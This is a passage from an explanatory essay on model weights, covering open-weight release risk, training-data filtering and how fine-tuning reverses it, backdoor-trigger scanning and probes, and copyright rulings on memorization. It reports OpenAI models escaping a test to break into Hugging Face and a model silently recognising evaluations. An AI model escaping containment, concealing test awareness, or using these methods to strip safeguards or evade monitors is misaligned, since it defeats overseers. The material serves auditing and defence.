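The copy gives the right output in all four cases. But both of its hidden units are 0 when both inputs are 0, and also when both inputs are 1, so no probe on them can tell these two cases apart, although a probe on the original could. The original gives the same output in both cases, so the copy could match its outputs without learning the distinction.

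Distillation can lose a language model's contents in the same way. A fact the model withholds appears in its answers only if somebody gets past its refusals, and a backdoor stays hidden unless a query happens to contain the trigger. Even the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would be far too few to extract weakly memorized text.

Some of the campaigns also collected the models' written reasoning, according to the US agencies. A competitor can learn more from this reasoning than from final answers, but still sees only what the model writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that it recognised certain tests as tests, although it never mentioned this in its text. A competitor could look for similar signs in a distilled model, but would need the original's weights or activations to check whether the original had them too.

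## What open release gives to auditors and to attackers

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone what a thief would otherwise have to steal, and it can't take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Withdrawing a download slows a model's spread, but existing copies keep working.

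Someone who downloads a model, like someone who steals one, can keep it until better interpretability tools exist, so the developer has to judge what people will be able to recover from it years later. Those tools will help auditors as well as attackers. But when an auditor finds a flaw in a published model, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, since anyone who wants to keep the flawed version can.

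### Marginal risk

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, assessed open-weight models by their marginal risk. This is the risk that publishing the weights adds to what people could already do with closed models and other technology, such as a web search:

marginal risk = expected harm with release − expected harm without release

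A model that only repeats information found in any university library poses little marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models of the time or to rule out restricting later ones, and it recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

The marginal risk of an open model changes after release. Its abilities, like those of a stolen model, matter less once better models are available, but the information it contains may keep its value. If the training data included an unpublished laboratory record, the marginal risk from that record could be close to zero on the day of release and rise sharply when somebody builds a tool that can extract it. A test limited to today's attacks would not measure that later risk.

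US policy has since moved towards testing models before release. But the main scheme, the White House's voluntary testing framework, exempts open-weight models, although they arguably pose the greatest risks, Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported in August 2026. A bill called the Frontier Act would let the government suspend models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. It had not become law by 4 December. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted safety standards across developers and jurisdictions.

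### Knowledge withheld and knowledge never learned

Someone with a model's weights could recover knowledge that training has only suppressed, but not knowledge the model never learned. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has them can remove the refusals. Unlearning was supposed to delete knowledge but has mostly hidden it. The remaining option is to keep text containing that knowledge out of the training data.

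O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this option on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the data for some of them in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks. This cleared about 92% of the main dataset cheaply.
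2. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which ones were actually about the dangerous topics.

Running both filtering stages took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. One model's training data went through only the keyword stage, which removed every document the list flagged. Another model's data also went through the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

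To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

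Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' abilities outside biology, on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. The filters also removed a good deal of harmless science, so there may be losses that those tests missed. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, so the tests would not have revealed a loss that appears only in very capable models.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on biology text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with the best earlier safeguards could resist. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful subjects. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used only unrelated Wikipedia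 text, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

But 300 million tokens is not much, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which could be harder to obtain. The papers and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed for their experiment had cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

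Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense they tried withstood further training combined with text in the prompt. The practical harm may be limited, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. A model that can search thousands of papers and combine their information is a bigger concern, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of how much missing knowledge limits a model at such tasks.

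Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of harm. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a habit such as rudeness needs no precise facts, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents. They also tried training models on deliberately false biology, which did not reliably help and often raised the models' test scores. Casper and colleagues add that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why.

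### When the missing data is easy to find

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering in a case where the removed data is public. They trained protein models of up to 3 billion weights without any viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on others, and the effect grew with model size. The researchers then reversed it by training the models on the missing sequences. This took more computing for larger models, but even for the largest it cost at most about $80. The developers of Evo 2 relied on the same kind of safeguard when they excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data.

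A developer can go further and train against the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical documents from the training data, but brought some of them back for occasional steps in the opposite direction. In simplified form, an ordinary training step changes the weights θ to make the model better at predicting a text:

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(ordinary text)

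where ℓ is the prediction error and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 such steps, they took one that made the model worse at predicting medical text:

θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text)

with c between 3 and 5. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one at predicting such papers:

| Weights in the model | Filtering documents | Filtering, then unlearning | Hiding single medical words | Filtering with suppression |
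|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, to about 20 times the figure for filtering alone, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest model was trained on. Predicting medical papers is also an easier target than answering medical questions, on which the suppressed model remained behind the filtered one until the end of the experiment. These token counts aren't directly comparable to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured something else.

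### What auditors gain

Technical staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute rate data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important ways to manage the risks of open weights. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that tests of inputs and outputs can't show what a model will do after somebody modifies it. Auditors should therefore modify the model themselves before release and measure the worst result. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

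An audit of this kind doesn't require publishing the weights, because a developer can give auditors full access on its own machines. Public release also lets people the developer didn't choose audit the model without anyone's permission, and audit it again when better tools exist. For example, researchers could use a natural-language autoencoder to look for hidden aims in an open-weight model. A university could afford to train such an autoencoder for a mid-sized model.

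Some developers also publish interpretability tools. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides sparse autoencoders and related tools for all sizes of Gemma 3, so an outsider who downloads it can start looking for features straight away. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. Unlike the researchers in this study, an auditor of a downloaded model usually doesn't know the trigger.

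Microsoft researchers found a way to look for unknown triggers that exploits memorization. A model that learned a backdoor from doctored examples often memorizes some of them, trigger included. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, recover them as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
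2. Search the outputs for strings that keep recurring, much as biologists search DNA for repeated patterns.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and check for signs that it is a trigger.

One of these signs is in the model's attention. If Aᵢⱼ is how strongly token i draws on token j, averaged over a range of layers, the scanner computes

a = average of Aᵢⱼ over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

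A real trigger tends to give a low value because a backdoored model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also changes the model's output and makes it more predictable. These checks require the weights, but not a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of what the backdoor does.

In 12 backdoored copies of one small model, the training examples the models output most often all contained the trigger. The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger. In the smallest model the researchers tested, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time. According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models that had learned to write insecure code. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the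 time.

The method works best on triggers that are fixed strings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner was tested on models of up to 14 billion weights and has no guarantee. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a separate experiment with a backdoor triggered by a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model was related to Harry Potter. The experiment used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording leaves much less to find.

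Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and had similar trouble. They could easily tell that the models were odd, but could not consistently recover the trigger. Two methods that searched for effective prompts never found it, because they kept finding other prompts that got past the model's refusals. A third, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, found it 42% of the time. All three assume that the auditor knows what the attacker wanted. Hughes and colleagues consider this assumption necessary because ordinary models contain many harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, a prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:" changes the language of the answer.

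An auditor with the weights can therefore catch some careless backdoors, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model is free of backdoors, even leaving aside those that cryptography can make undetectable. Monitoring a model in use may be more practical than searching it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored above 0.99 at detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without anyone knowing the trigger. An attacker who knew about a probe could still design a backdoor to evade it.

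### Whether to publish the tools

The skills people use to maintain models also help them damage models. *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) studies when a language-model agent can find and undo faults in vision models, and an attacker could use similar skills to introduce faults. Publishing interpretability research makes such skills more widely available, and in 2023 researchers argued about whether to publish it.

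In April of that year, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that interpretability researchers should be ready to stop publishing. He worried that a real understanding of how networks work would help people build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. In a modest example of such help, the designers of H3, a 2022 language-model architecture, had already tested it on a task based on induction heads, a copying mechanism that interpretability researchers had described.

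Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan replied later that month that no single rule would fit every case. They argued that publishing lets others check the results, brings people into the field and spreads methods that make models safer. They proposed weighing how much a finding would help alignment against how much it would help capabilities, with low-risk work published openly and work more open to misuse shared first with a small group of trusted people.

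Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues released the models and code for *Deep Ignorance* but withheld the documents that their filter had removed, which would have helped anyone trying to reverse the filtering. Casper and colleagues argue for more openness overall, because outsiders can't evaluate a safeguard if developers publish the weights without their methods and test results. *Position* (2026) raises a different objection, that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A government could filter political history out of a model's training data with the same methods that remove dangerous biology.

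AI agents such as GPT-6 Astra have changed this debate since 2023. They can easily apply a published technique to many models, so publication now helps far more people than the few specialists who would once have understood the paper. This strengthens the case for caution about publishing techniques that mainly help attackers. It also makes publishing a good auditing method more valuable, since anyone with an agent could use it to check a model before installing it.

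### The dispute of July 2026

The dispute over open weights became public in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that performed nearly as well as leading American ones. Reports followed that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter against restrictions. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

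Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that people can modify them in ways that are hard to trace. But it points out that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many teams can look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Defenders also need capable models.

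Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He wrote that a ban would stop American businesses from using the models but not the people likely to misuse them. He called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, thinks attackers usually have the advantage.

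Both sides could cite an incident from the same month, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya stresses that no open-weight model was responsible. SGNL (2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and began its investigation with open-source models before OpenAI had connected the activity to its tests. The incident is good evidence that closed models can be dangerous and that open ones are useful to defenders, but weak evidence that open release is safe, because publishing the weights of the models that broke in would have let anyone use them without safeguards.

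The comparison with open-source software is only partly right. When programmers find a flaw in a web server, the people who run the server install the fix because the flaw endangers them. A model that helps people make weapons endangers others, and the people who want that help have no reason to install a safer version. The comparison works better for backdoors, because the user is a likely victim and would want to switch to a safer version. Both sides also have a commercial interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips or services for running open ones.

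### A release decision

Suppose an institute takes a public model with 8 billion weights and fine-tunes it on 20 million tokens of its own unpublished research on dangerous pathogens. The model helps the institute's scientists plan safer experiments and refuses hazardous requests. The institute wants to publish the model for other laboratories.

The base model is already public, so almost all the added risk of release comes from the institute's records. The model's refusals offer little protection once the weights are out. Publishing the weights would also let anyone compute how they differ from the base model's, and many of the more successful reading methods need that difference. The model's limited capacity wouldn't protect the records either, since they take up about 80 MB as plain text and a model of this size might hold 3.6 GB of memorized data, about 45 times as much.

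The institute is better placed than any attacker to measure how much the model memorized, because it has the original records. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each passage in them and compares these with the probabilities of similar passages kept out of training. Suppose 2% of the passages are likely enough for someone to extract now. Another 25% are more probable than anything in the unseen records, but still so unlikely in absolute terms that sampling would never produce them. An ordinary extraction test would report only the 2%. The other 25% is also in the weights in some form, and future tools might recover it.

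A model can retain facts without retaining their exact wording, so the institute also needs to test what the model can do. Auditors train both the new model and the public base on the same openly available biology text, then give both the same questions, with and without relevant papers in the prompt. If the new model does no better than the base, the records added little that these tests can detect.

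The institute now has to weigh the benefit against the risk. Let b be the benefit of publishing the model over letting approved laboratories use it on the institute's servers. Let p be the probability that publication leads someone to recover and misuse the records while they are still dangerous, and H the harm that would follow. On expected value alone, publishing makes sense only if

b > pH

If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, p has to be below 0.1%. Such a low estimate would be hard to defend for a file that people can study indefinitely with improving tools. The institute can also postpone publication and reconsider in two years, but it can never reverse a release.

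Publishing the model after unlearning would be a poor compromise, because no test can show that the records are gone. The institute should instead train a second model from the public base, on records with the dangerous parts removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest a similar arrangement for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a full one for trusted users. Their method filters individual tokens, so the institute wouldn't have to discard a whole record because of one hazardous paragraph.

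The institute could also confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training and delete those weights before release. Maiwald and colleagues describe this as a way to get models with and without that knowledge from one training run, and Amodei calls related research promising. Whichever method the institute chooses, it should repeat the memorization and training tests on the version it plans to publish, since filters miss things.

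On these assumptions, the institute should publish the second model if it passes and keep the first on its own servers. The decision would be different if the records were already freely available online, because publishing the first model would then reveal little that people couldn't find for themselves. The main question would be how much easier the model made the records to use.

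## Copyright: whether weights are a copy of the training works

A developer that publishes a model's weights may also be publishing some of the books, songs and photographs the model was trained on. If someone can extract a work from the weights, the weights file may count as a copy of that work. Anyone who stores or distributes the file would then need a licence from the copyright owner or a legal exception.

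Whether a model's weights are a copy of the training works is a separate question from whether the training was lawful. The dataset used to train a model certainly contains copies. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US developers admit this and argue that the copying is fair use, an exception for some unlicensed uses. Most of the courts that have ruled on training language models have so far accepted that argument, but they were all trial courts. No US court has yet decided whether a trained model contains copies. Courts have mostly rejected the broader claim, which one judge called "nonsensical", that a model is automatically a "derivative work" of everything it trained on.

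In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether a model was itself a copy, and gave opposite answers.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The songs included "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA gave the court examples of simple prompts that made GPT-4 and GPT-4o output the lyrics almost word for word. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* reports that the models had no internet access, so they could not have looked the lyrics up.

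According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, OpenAI argued that its models stored only statistical knowledge and that any infringement was due to users' prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on 11 November. The judges reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models' output to match them by coincidence, and concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025). The details of how memorization works did not matter. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that, under the ruling, it is enough that suitable tools can, with some probability, make the work perceptible again.

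OpenAI also relied on an EU exception that lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for patterns. The court accepted that this exception covers assembling a training dataset but found that it does not cover memorization, because the resulting copy was neither temporary nor necessary for the analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) concludes that the exception still covers training that does not lead to memorization. Lemley and Cooper doubt that developers can eliminate memorization, so this condition is hard to meet.

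The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

Critics accept that the outputs matched the lyrics but dispute what the court concluded from this. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that all the evidence concerned what people could get ChatGPT to output, and that the court assumed what this showed about the weights. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as a reproduction, even though the model holds no physical copy.

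Lemley and Cooper respond to a similar argument from other researchers, who compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain. The scan contains clues, but a separate system produces the picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that a language model has no separate system, since the model that stores the information also writes the text. A prompt can affect whether the text comes out, but a short prompt cannot supply hundreds of words of lyrics. This answers the factual objection well but leaves Wyczik's legal objection open, because a court could accept that the information is in the weights and still decide that it should not legally count as a copy.

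In a later case, the same court needed even less evidence. GEMA sued Suno, whose AI generates songs, and showed that Suno's outputs reproduced existing melodies. According to Conventus Law, Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs. The court replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the probabilities stay the same each time. It accepted one matching output per work as enough and refused to commission an expert opinion.

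One long match between a model's output and a work can be good evidence that the model memorized the work. But it does not show how easily the model reproduces it, because a claimant might have needed one attempt or a thousand to get the match.

### Photographs in London

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and had abandoned its copyright claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy".

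Getty argued that Stability's model was an infringing copy because creating its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs.

On 4 November 2025, the High Court rejected the claim. The judge accepted that training on Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). The judge described the weights as purely the product of patterns learned in training. In November 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was about to take its case to the Court of Appeal.

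The ruling leaves open how much Stable Diffusion memorized. Lemley and Cooper quote Stability's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, as saying that the company had squeezed 2 billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is at most two bytes per image on average, but as with books, a model can still store a few works in detail. Lemley and Cooper also cite research that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. The court did not need to measure how often this happens, because Getty's case did not depend on it.

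The Munich ruling is equally limited as evidence about GPT-4. It concerns nine songs, whose lyrics probably appear on many websites, and models are more likely to memorize repeated text. The ruling does not show whether GPT-4 contains a less famous song, let alone a typical novel.

Both courts could therefore be right about the facts. They considered different models and kinds of work, and Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* notes that the evidence from prompts and the legal concept of reproduction both differed markedly. A future claimant in London could bring the kind of extraction evidence that GEMA had. It is harder to reconcile the courts' views on whether weights can be both patterns and copies. The London judge treated the weights as patterns and therefore not as copies, while the Munich court held that numbers describing patterns can also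 contain a particular text. The extraction experiments support the Munich court on this technical point, since a model that can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* must have stored much more than general patterns of English.

### The case before the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle how EU law applies to weights, but its first case on generative AI may not do so. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them. In April 2025, a Budapest court referred four questions to the EU court, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

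In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended that the Court of Justice of the European Union decline to answer the training questions. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also reasoned that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. The opinion does discuss training hypothetically, including the status of the trained model, but Szpunar warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

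His main advice concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering a question. He thinks reusing them can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Those articles reach the model as input, so this advice would apply even if the weights contained nothing from Like Company.

The judges do not have to follow the opinion. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. A year before the opinion, Verfassungsblog (2025) predicted that the court could probably avoid deciding whether a model is a copy.

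Other publishers also lack evidence about what the model was trained on. A publisher whose articles the model memorized could extract them, as GEMA did with its lyrics. For other articles, the available tests of whether a model was trained on a text are too weak to serve as proof. Google also keeps Gemini's weights private, so a publisher could not use the most sensitive methods without a court order.

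### A functional test for the United States

In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office took a broad view of when weights count as copies. According to Lemley and Cooper's summary, the Office reasons that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is also a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no case in support. The report does not bind the courts, and it leaves them to decide when a model "contains" a work.

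The Copyright Act is a poor guide to whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on. The Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed, but it counts a work as "fixed" only if the author gave permission. Taken literally, these definitions mean that no copy could ever infringe. Courts have ignored this problem, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that the wording alone cannot settle what counts as a copy in a model.

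They expect courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They give the example of Microsoft Word, which anyone can use to produce *Hamlet*, but only by typing in the whole play. Someone opening a saved copy needs to supply only the file's name. The amount of information the user must supply therefore helps show whether the work was already there.

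A language model can resemble either one, depending on the work. Llama 3.1 70B produced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from only the opening words and chapter headings. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of that book. Experiments that give the model half of a book and ask for the other half are weaker evidence under this test, because the user supplies so much of the text.

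Lemley and Cooper doubt that a court would find that the weights contain a copy of a work that comes out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 reproduces a passage and the other 999 produce something new. Nobody would say that the 999 new texts were already stored in the model. If the model composed those on the spot, perhaps it composed the matching one the same way. They compare the weights in such a case to ingredients that make the work only when someone combines them in the right way.

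Lemley and Cooper also give the main reason to doubt this argument, which is that the matching passage may be far more probable than the other outputs because the model was trained on it. If the passage has a probability of one in 1,000 and each of the others has a probability of one in 100 million, another 1,000 attempts would probably produce the passage again but none of the others. Cooper and James Grimmelmann argued in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a work is in the model if the probability of generating it is too high to be a coincidence. Lemley and Cooper now treat this as a test of memorization in the technical sense, and say that a legal copy requires more.

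The choice of test matters for many works. The table shows how the functional test and the Munich court's reasoning would apply to books that researchers have studied in Llama 3.1 70B. No court has ruled on these examples.

| What comes out of the model | Example | Functional test | Munich reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole book, from its opening words | *Harry Potter* | Probably a copy | Copy |
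| Passages, but only after many attempts | Parts of *The Da Vinci Code* | Probably not a copy | Probably a copy |
| Nothing in any realistic number of attempts, though the probabilities show memorization | Other parts of *The Da Vinci Code* | Not a copy | Unclear |
| Almost nothing, and no attempt at the whole book succeeds | *Sandman Slim* | Not a copy | Probably not a copy |

But the number of attempts depends on how the software picks tokens. If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 87%, random sampling produces the passage about once in 1,000 attempts, while always picking the most likely token produces it every time with the same weights. A court that applied the functional test would have to decide which settings to consider, even if extraction research stopped today.

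Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, although he had no clients in the field as of July 2026. The functional test would be better for developers than the Munich approach, but worse than the rule the two writers would prefer, which would make developers liable only when a model outputs infringing text.

### A file that becomes a copy later

Suppose a developer publishes a model in 2026, and no known method can extract a certain novel from it. In 2029 somebody releases a tool that recovers the novel in a minute. Nobody has changed the file, but under the functional test it now contains a copy of the novel. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a model contains a copy depends on "the state of the art of extraction research", and think later methods will probably extract more than today's.

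On one reading of what happened in 2029, the novel was in the file all along and the tool proved it. This fits the technical facts, but a developer could then be liable for years of distribution that looked lawful under every test available at the time. On another reading, the file became a copy in 2029 because extraction became easy. The developer would not be liable for the earlier years, but we would have to accept that a copy came into existence without anyone making one.

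The Copyright Act does not clearly favour either reading. It covers works fixed "by any method now known or later developed", but that phrase describes how the work gets into the object. The Act separately requires that people can perceive or reproduce the work from the object, with a machine if necessary, and does not specify whether that machine must already exist.

One reply is to judge extraction by what ordinary users can do. A novel that only a specialist can recover would then not count as a copy, and a new research tool would not immediately change the status of old models. This test fits the evidence in Munich, where simple prompts were enough to extract the works. It also fits a US rule that excuses trivial copying, under which courts consider whether an ordinary observer would notice the work. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts might extend this rule to copies that are hard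 to extract, although they cite a study finding that the defence usually fails.

But the abilities of ordinary users change as well. An AI agent could now run beam search, a specialist technique, for someone who had never heard of it. A test based on ordinary users would probably delay the change in a file's status until a research method becomes a convenient program. It would also treat identical weights differently, because a model behind a chat window can have filters that a downloaded one lacks.

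Another reply is to judge a file by the methods available when somebody distributed it. A developer could then test a model before release, keep the results and rely on them later. This is the fairer rule for the original release, but it works less well for a file that stays online. Each download makes a new copy, so a download in 2030 would be judged by the methods available in 2030. Two companies could have identical files, one lawful and one not, because they downloaded them in different years.

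Testing before release would also be incomplete. Cooper and colleagues needed more than a year of computing time to test 200 books. A developer could check famous works and those of likely claimants, but not everything in the training data.

Some extraction methods raise a further difficulty because they alter the weights. Lemley and Cooper cite a 2026 experiment in which fine-tuning a model on some books made it reproduce other books from its original training. The altered weights are a different file, so a developer could argue that the original was never a copy. But if the fine-tuning data did not contain the recovered text, that text must have come from the original weights. A court would have to decide whether the need for fine-tuning makes extraction too difficult for the original weights to count as a copy.

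An expert can point to the exact bits that store a book in a text file, but nobody can generally do this for a model, which helps developers argue that it contains only statistics. An interpretability tool that located the weights responsible for a particular novel, and reproduced the text from them without a prompt, would make that argument much harder to sustain. Such a tool might also help a developer show that a disputed output came from general knowledge of a genre, or find the memorized text and remove it.

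Lemley and Cooper's preferred rule would make developers liable only for infringing outputs. This would avoid most of the uncertainty, because a new extraction tool would not change the legal status of any file. The rule would work worst for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see or filter their outputs. A copyright owner would have to find and sue individual users, most of whom run the model privately.

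### Developers, hosts and downloaders

If a weights file is a copy, the developer is the most obvious defendant, because it made the file. The Munich court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's outputs. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* explains that OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and controlled their design, and that the prompts were simple. This reasoning would be weaker if a user had spent days searching for prompts that defeated the filters.

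A US developer has more possible defences. It could argue that a copy inside the model is fair use for the same reasons as the copies in the training dataset, especially if the model never outputs the work. Lemley and Cooper think this argument is plausible, but note that the model, unlike the dataset, is usually a commercial product, which might count against it. A developer might also argue that it never chose to copy the work, since memorization was a side effect of training.

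Publishing the weights increases a developer's legal risk, because every download makes another copy. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the London judge found that Stability had imported the model into the UK by offering the weights for download, which people in the UK then downloaded. The judge also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know it. Training abroad would therefore not necessarily protect a developer whose model did contain copies.

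A host such as Hugging Face stores the weights and sends out new copies, so it could be liable too. US and EU law generally protect hosts from damages for material their users upload, if they remove it promptly once they know it is unlawful. This system works for a pirated film because the host can check a complaint by watching the film. To check a complaint about weights, the host would have to repeat the extraction and decide whether it was easy enough for the weights to count as a copy.

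A company that downloads the weights also makes a copy. Lemley and Cooper give the example of saving a Llama 3 model to a corporate server, which could infringe even if nobody asks the model for a protected work. The downloader has the same fair use argument as the developer, and probably a stronger one if it uses the model for something unrelated to the work. But it knows less about the risk, because it usually cannot see what the model was trained on.

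For any of them, an order to destroy the weights may be more serious than damages. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons not to destroy a whole model over a few memorized works, but removing only those works is unreliable because unlearning often leaves the information in place. A developer ordered to destroy a model could delete the weights on its own servers but not the copies that other people had already downloaded.

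## Data protection, trade secrets and export control

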